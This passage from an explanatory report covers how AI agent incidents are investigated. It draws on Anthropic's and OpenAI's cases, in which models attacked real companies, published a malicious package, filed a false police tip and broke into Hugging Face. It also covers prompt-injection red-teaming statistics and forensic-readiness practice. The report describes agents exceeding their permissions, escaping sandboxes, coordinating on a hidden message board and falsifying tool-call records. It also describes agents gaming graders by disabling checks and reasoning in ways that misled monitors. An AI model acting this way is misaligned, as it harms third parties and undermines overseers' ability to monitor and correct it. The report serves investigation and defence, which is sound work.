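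Many deployers don't have the reasoning trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. A summary is a separate piece of model output, and it may leave out a sentence of doubt that an investigator is looking for. The support company would have to ask the model provider for the original, if the provider had kept it.

### Anthropic's review of its evaluations

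Anthropic used nearly all of these methods in its 2026 investigations and changed its mind about the cause along the way. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three incidents within a day. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

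All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within an hour. The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost contact with its target and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into a company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

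In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the models had believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning traces. It also noted with cautious optimism that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* fits this account, explaining that a misunderstanding had left the connection open, so the models had not "escaped" their environment.

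The July review used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from doing so. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

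Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases is a sensible but weak check, because the people who designed the scan already knew what those cases looked like. The record of the January incident had existed for about seven months before anyone read it for this purpose.

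### The September revision

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. It now attributed the incidents to the open connection, to biased reasoning that favoured whatever reading of the evidence let the models carry on, and to the models' recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

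Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the model's original run, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the trace clearly shows Mythos 5 making that judgement for about 1%. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so during the task.

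Researchers then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from chosen points.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI attack | Added technical signs that the internet was real | Traces saying the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | No uploads by the original route; in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
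| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if three turns had passed since |
| Internal research model, where it had originally stopped | Nothing | It stopped in only 5.5% of runs |
| Internal research model, after losing its target | Offered a penalty-free way to end the task | It ended the task in every run |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Added a record showing an established business | Actions against the site barely moved, from 69% to 67% of runs |
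| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Actions fell to 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |

These results suggest that the models failed for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real and attacked because it assumed that it had permission, so its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about whether the company was real. The internal model badly needed a way to give up. Its decision to stop had looked like progress in July but turned out to be mostly luck, which shows why one run, however well recorded, doesn't establish how a model tends to behave.

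The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Anthropic concludes that the model's awareness that it might cause real harm was not enough to deter it, and considers its actions consistent with knowing that the internet was real. But the experiments don't show that it knew this during the original run. A model could write that a target "might be real" while still thinking it probably isn't, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped once a line in the tool output made it clear that the target was real.

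Anthropic has other evidence that the stated belief wasn't quite honest. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. It admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding anyway. Wording also affected the other models' answers. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. An investigator who interviews a model after an incident should try several phrasings and keep all the answers.

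Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with tools that turn it into words. Mythos 5's trace described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and 44 of these showed some internal sign of "this is real". The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak.

Mythos 5's willingness to admit possible harm had fallen to almost zero by the time it published the package, then jumped to about 40% right after the harness compacted its context for the second time. Without the harness's log of when compaction happened, that jump would look spontaneous.

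An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the trace led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the trace and left the tool calls and results, the rate rose to about 50%. The trace helped in the internal model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had identified the harm in its trace. It therefore makes sense to run such a monitor twice, once with the trace and once without.

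Tracing the behaviour back to training proved harder, and Anthropic found no single root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. It released that version because employees found it more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

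A second experiment tested whether flawed training tasks teach recklessness. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models could win by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, and none of the production models did. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this behaviour, but it can't show that this happened in Mythos 5, whose training was different and much more varied.

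All of these tests share some weaknesses. The edited transcripts still contained hours of the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. This is reasonable, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. The company was also investigating itself. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, and signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

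A separate incident makes the July explanation less convincing. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had turned on internet access deliberately, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain those actions.

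### Live websites and a false police tip

The incidents so far all happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where someone had told the model to attack something. The cases Anthropic published on 9 October were more ordinary.

| Events | Setting | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Four incidents reported in July and September | Evaluations that Irregular built | Open by mistake |
| Mythos 5 incident reported in August | Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | Deliberate |
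| Actions on live websites reported in October | A mixture of evaluations and Anthropic's internal use | Live websites |
| False police tip, part of the October disclosures | A task on randomly chosen webpages, which the Associated Press counts among tests | Live website |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. That reason is fair, but without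 the names outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement of the impact.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

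Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That fits the link-shortening well but the police tip poorly, since nothing in the published account suggests that anything was blocking the model. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the task itself looks like the larger cause of the tip, because a model told to make up tasks and perform them on random live pages will sooner or later reach a form that nobody should submit as an exercise. The model also made a cognitive error by failing to recognise the murder inquiry's form as one of these. Training against persistence may do little about either cause. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which deals with the larger cause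 more directly.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and the police had not known about it before. They searched the website's records and found the tip, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded.

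## How the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was reconstructed

The evidence of the incident was split between two companies. Hugging Face had records of what someone had done to its systems, and OpenAI had records of the agents that did it. Neither company knew until 20 July 2026 that the records described the same incident. Anthropic did not have this problem when the incident prompted it to review its own evaluations, because it knew whose models had acted and had the transcripts.

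The agents were taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation, ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards off. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and used login credentials that other people had exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied credentials, private data and source code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

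| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other during training runs; reached the internet by 26 May | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI server | An alert went off; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise and rebuilt the server |
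| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board; entered Hugging Face on 11 July | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems in later evaluation runs | Another monitoring alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | | The companies matched their evidence; OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

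### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion from a combination of signals picked out by its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend response was too slow.

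The investigators had a log of the attacker's actions. It begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and its daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. About 4,900 of those actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the production systems, and one of the earliest was a command run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) outside Hugging Face. Some of the log must therefore have come from outside Hugging Face's production servers. The agents ran much of the operation through public services, including Hugging Face's public platform, so they may have left copies of their commands where investigators could find them.

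Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse the whole log. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. Its detailed timeline of 27 July groups the roughly 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Even this condensed version is far too long for one person to check closely. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the timeline with the little that OpenAI had published by then.

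The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face recovered, and the agents may have taken others. The two companies' timelines also don't quite match. Hugging Face dates the first administrator-level command on an outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI says its agents first ran code on an outside sandbox at 08:30. The companies may be describing different machines, but an investigator combining the two logs would have to establish whether they are before relying on the order of events.

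Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

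The log recorded what the attacker had done but not which organisation was behind it. The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, went through public services and used real users' tokens, so the accounts they used pointed to the wrong people. Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model was involved. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

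### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI could have discovered the behaviour much earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on Artifactory, a server from which agents install software, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and began replying. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents getting forbidden internet access. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count this among several missed chances.

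On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

After the outage on 4 July, responders found unauthorised accounts and software on the server. OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used to gain administrator access, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point or did not see why it mattered. The responders to the June alert had identified the board about a week earlier, so OpenAI had the information, but the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations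 did not have it in front of them. Within about a day of the restart, agents had regained internet access and had a new message board.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July finally exposed the incident, but it concerned a different break-in, in which agents in later runs were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders at first had no evidence linking this to Hugging Face. They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

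### Three matches

OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service ("Organization 1" in the report). The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that this reply was when OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

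The credential match proved little on its own, since two thieves can steal the same credential. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Together, the three matches were convincing. None came from a system designed for attribution. Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name in its evidence at least four days before anyone connected it with OpenAI's agents, and the link emerged only because OpenAI called about something else.

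### Shared credentials and the rebuilt server

Before the rebuild, OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same login for Artifactory, so the server's records could show that an agent had left a message but not which of thousands it was. This is the service-account problem from the support case on a far larger scale. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in early July, but the server still had no separate identity to record for each agent. To find out which agent wrote a message in the later attack, investigators had to search the agents' transcripts for the action that created it.

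The agents also had trouble identifying who had sent a message, and they partly solved the problem. They gave themselves names, and on 13 July nineteen of them began publishing cryptographic keys and signing messages so that other agents could verify the sender. They signed 429 messages that day, a small share of the total.

Rebuilding the server stopped one attack but also erased the earlier message board, because the new server started with an empty cache. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, and its report gives exact times for individual messages from May and June, so the company evidently kept some of this evidence. The outside reviewers received only one transcript from before the rebuild and saw no messages from the board between 26 June and 6 July.

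OpenAI copied the second board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to systems it ran on, so agents could have altered or deleted messages before the copy was made. The reviewers thought this unlikely, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try, but they couldn't rule it out.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

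| Visit | Transcripts available | What the reviewers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence; the complete message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These covered only about 30% of the agent activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | These covered nearly all agents that used the main board |

Wijk and colleagues discovered the gap in the second set of transcripts by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. On the third visit, they repeated the test with 100 messages of all kinds. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely agent for another six. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample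 of 100 is a little too small to support "well over 95%", since the true share could plausibly be just under 95%, and the test didn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. Any investigator can still use the same check when someone else has selected the evidence.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The reviewers worked from timestamps that happened to appear in them, for instance in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating those too. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to chart a four-day attack but not always to determine which of two agents acted first.

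The review found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents organised the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. No person had given that agent authority over the rest, so a record of official delegations would not have shown this arrangement.

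The review by Wijk and colleagues also pointed to a different motive from the one in OpenAI's report, which describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. The reviewers found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. They didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. The reviewers concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. Only the reasoning traces pointed to this explanation. A log of tool calls would have shown agents downloading evaluation data, and an investigator would reasonably have inferred that they wanted the answers.

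The third visit also showed that agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

### What the reviewers could not test

OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack, so neither the reviewers nor OpenAI's own researchers could rerun it with one thing changed. That ruled out the experiments that had been most useful in Anthropic's investigation. The review couldn't establish, for example, whether an agent would have attacked Hugging Face if its task had been solvable. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, although never-solved tasks made up only 22% of the evaluation. This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks drew agents to the board, but not that they were a necessary cause of the attack.

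The reviewers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using an estimated $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. They warned that this could weaken the findings, Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk.

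### Was the review independent?

OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the activity in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not check its account of the missed warnings, where the company had most reason to be selective. Jackson and Ford call the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

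Wijk and colleagues answer some of this criticism. They took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI invited them back twice when they said the data was incomplete, and built the last dataset using a simple search similar to one they had proposed. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

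The outside investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting similar investigations, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. There is little reason to doubt their counts of agents and messages, since OpenAI could have disputed them and they don't make the company look good. The tone and emphasis are more open to doubt, because readers can't tell what a less cautious draft would have contained.

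The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, before the review began, METR had called for investigations of the worst incidents to be led or reviewed by independent researchers who could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Either kind of access would have let the reviewers answer questions they could not answer from six days of reading.

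### What carries over to ordinary deployments

The methods that worked best were fairly simple. Hugging Face's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the attack without help from the attacker's side, and the two companies compared specific identifiers as soon as they spoke. OpenAI's transcripts later made it possible to link actions to individual agents and their reasons. The worst failures were mainly in communication rather than missing data. People saw warning signs in May and June, but OpenAI had no reliable way to get those warnings to the people who could stop the evaluation.

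OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A monitor improved after an incident should catch that incident, so a harder test is whether staff still respond to alerts after a month of false alarms. Small companies can adopt the pause rule without building the monitor. Small companies also need a single list of past alerts, so that whoever handles a new alert can find earlier ones.

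The company with the support inbox would have a much smaller job, because a person can read its six log entries in a few minutes without $400,000 worth of AI analysis. But it would probably have less evidence per run than OpenAI did, because a company that rents a model often can't see the raw reasoning. If its supplier responded to the leak by reinstalling the harness, that might erase the only full trace. Before reinstalling it, the supplier should copy the logs and memory to separate storage, even if that keeps the agent offline for another hour.

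If each run had its own credential, the company would not have to search transcripts to find which run was responsible. The company should also make its agents recognisable to outsiders, for instance by signing their requests and publishing an address for reports. Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI to call about stolen credentials. Someone who receives a harmful message from a support agent should be able to identify the company behind it without waiting for a call.

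## Red-teaming and the records it needs

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident started from harm that had already happened, whereas red-teamers work before an agent has harmed anyone. Each group can use the other's cases. If a red-teamer gets a support agent to leak an address, the company can check whether its logs would explain such a leak. Red-teamers can also take a real leak that an investigator has explained and try to cause it again in the next version.

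Both exchanges depend on records. A red-team report that contains only "agent leaked customer data" isn't enough to repeat the attack, and a production log without the database result is hard to turn into a test. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that near misses are useful too. The blocked draft A in the support log was a near miss, and a company that saves such events gets test cases without anyone being hurt. Testing can't replace logging, however, because agents combine tools and outside data while they run, so an incident may arise from conditions that never occurred in testing.

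### What attackers have managed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names. They also simulated the tools, so a successful attack on a medical assistant exposed no real patient's data. The 44 scenarios covered leaks of private data, forbidden actions, prohibited content and goals that conflicted with the agent's rules. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times.

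Attacks placed in outside material, such as a document or web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, while attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time. Support agents are exposed to the first kind because they read mail from strangers. The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks per scenario, most models did so in nearly all scenarios.

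Government testers have shown how much a red-teaming result depends on the attacker's effort. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent.

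CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would almost always have produced at least one success, so some tasks must have stayed difficult despite repeated attempts.

A later competition also required attacks to stay hidden from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even Opus failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary, so investigators could discover the attack only from the trace.

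Newer models resist many of these attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that, as of fall 2026, attacks carried over from the competition platform succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the paper's own attacker, a swarm of AI agents that share notes as they search for attacks, still succeeded against the most robust models. Automated attackers can also outperform people against older models. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded on its first try in 28.6% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, where human competitors had averaged 1.0%. This comparison may overstate the automated attacker's advantage, because the human figure includes every exploratory attempt.

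### Success rates and harm

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that work under a test's conditions. To estimate the harm from attacks on a deployed agent, a company would also need to know how often attacks occur and what a successful one does.

A support agent that reads 1,000 emails a day and falls for 5% of attacks will fall for one about every 200 days if one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and one every two days if one in 100 does. The success rate is the same in both cases, but no red-team test measures the share of emails that contain attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research finding that real attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, though that could change as agents gain access to more valuable systems.

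The success rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing the successes in the 2025 competition by the attempts gives about 3.4%, but the organisers' average rate, which counts user sessions, is 12.7%. An average also gives every success equal weight. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files for ransom, and a low success rate on the second could matter more than a high one on the first.

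Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, since an automated attacker later did far better on the same scenarios. The rates are more useful for comparing models or versions under identical conditions.

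They also leave out failures that involve no attacker. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined 72 reported incidents in which agents did real-world harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. The true share may be lower, because a deleted database gets noticed and reported while a well-hidden attack may not. Even so, a company that tests only for prompt injection probably isn't testing for most of the accidents it will have.

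### Turning incidents into tests

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild reported incidents as tests that anyone can rerun. In one incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. The researchers built a small project whose test suite used the production database, and a control that was identical except that its tests used a temporary database. They ran current models on both.

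The models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across 108 replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. The method can show that a hazard causes harm in the models tested, but not that it caused the original incident, because outsiders don't have the company's logs. Reports often omit the model or the system prompt, so the researchers had to fill these gaps with neutral defaults. News accounts also contain mistakes. Of 253 incident records, 76 needed correcting after being checked against a better source, and two directly contradicted the sources.

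A company with a full trace could build a much closer copy of the case, using the actual prompt, permissions and tool results, and rerun it before each release. Wang and colleagues put the cost of auditing a new model on their whole set at $0.54 to $47, so cost is a weak reason not to do this.

### What a red-team report has to keep

A later tester needs to repeat the finding, and then to repeat it again after the fix. For that, the report should keep the following:

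| Record | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, system prompt, harness and tools, with their settings | An attack may stop working because the supplier changed the model, not because anyone fixed the weakness |
| The agent's permissions and the data it could reach | A leak may be possible only with access that the live agent lacks, or the live agent may have more access |
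| The attack, and where the agent encountered it | The same text can work in an email and fail in the chat |
| Full traces, including failed attempts | They show how close the failures came and whether a control or the model stopped them |
| The number of attempts, and how the tester chose and judged them | One success in three tries and one in 3,000 are different findings |
| Each fix, its date and the results of the retest | Without them nobody can tell whether the weakness is still open |

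Red-teaming records need the number of attempts, which is easy to leave out. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Suppose an attack on the support agent works 5% of the time, and after a fix the tester tries it 20 times without success. If the fix did nothing, the chance of that result would still be about 36% (0.95^20). The tester needs 59 failed attempts in a row to bring this chance below 5%.

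A retest should vary the original attack as well as repeat it, because Wang and colleagues found that defences which check the text of an action still let some rephrased attacks through. Attacks that beat strong models are especially worth keeping. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they tended to work on weaker models too, but not the other way around.

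A fix needs a control condition as much as an incident does. After each tool output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It stayed between 83% and 98% with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, so the reduction came from the warning's content rather than the interruption.

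### Reading the traces of tests

People often read only an evaluation's score, though the traces can show that the score is wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in a popular test where agents act as airline customer service staff. In nine tasks, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

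The researchers measured how many tasks an agent completed correctly on all five tries. After they removed the faulty tasks, the average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The increase may therefore slightly overstate the correction, but there is little doubt that the original scores were misleading.

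Traces also revealed a weakness that did not show up in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the test, but simulated customers who kept pushing got GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often. That difference would matter to a company choosing between them for its support inbox.

Scores can also be too high. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found real test questions among the worked examples of an agent supplied with the same family of tests, and dropped that agent from the analysis. In late 2025, CAISI searched its own evaluation logs with an AI tool and had people check the successful cases of cheating the tool found. GPT-5 had downloaded published solutions to hacking exercises. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic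 grader accepted this. o4-mini disabled the check that detected a bug instead of fixing the bug. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, which were fairly rare.

These actions matter beyond the accuracy of the score because an agent that disables a check in a test may also do it in a customer's software. Anthropic's transcript reviews found real break-ins in runs that people had filed as routine evaluations.

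Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep everything the agent received, each step it took, and its final answer, together with the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. Someone who has only the answer and a "pass" can't discover that the grader was wrong. Models used to read the logs make mistakes too, so the researchers recommend comparing their labels with human ones on logs that nobody used to write the models' instructions. They argue that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than performing a long task, so a model that does poorly as an agent can still be decent at reading logs.

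### A forensic-readiness exercise

Red-teaming tests whether an agent can fail. A forensic-readiness exercise tests whether the company could explain the failure afterwards, using only the records it would really have. The support company could run one like this:

1. A planner outside the investigation team chooses a failure and writes down the truth about it. Here, a faulty database filter returns another customer's record.
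2. The planner stages it in a copy of the live system, with invented customers, an email address the company controls, and the logging used in production. Running the same task without the faulty filter confirms that the filter causes the leak.
3. The logs then sit for as long as a real complaint might take to arrive, perhaps three weeks, so that routine deletion takes its course.
4. The investigators receive the complaint and the production logs. They don't get the planner's notes or any extra traces from the test.
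5. Within a fixed time, they name the cause, the authority the agent used and the data affected. They cite a log entry for each answer, and may answer "cannot tell".
6. The planner compares the answers with the truth, and also with what the logs could support.
7. The company fixes the gaps and repeats the exercise with a different failure.

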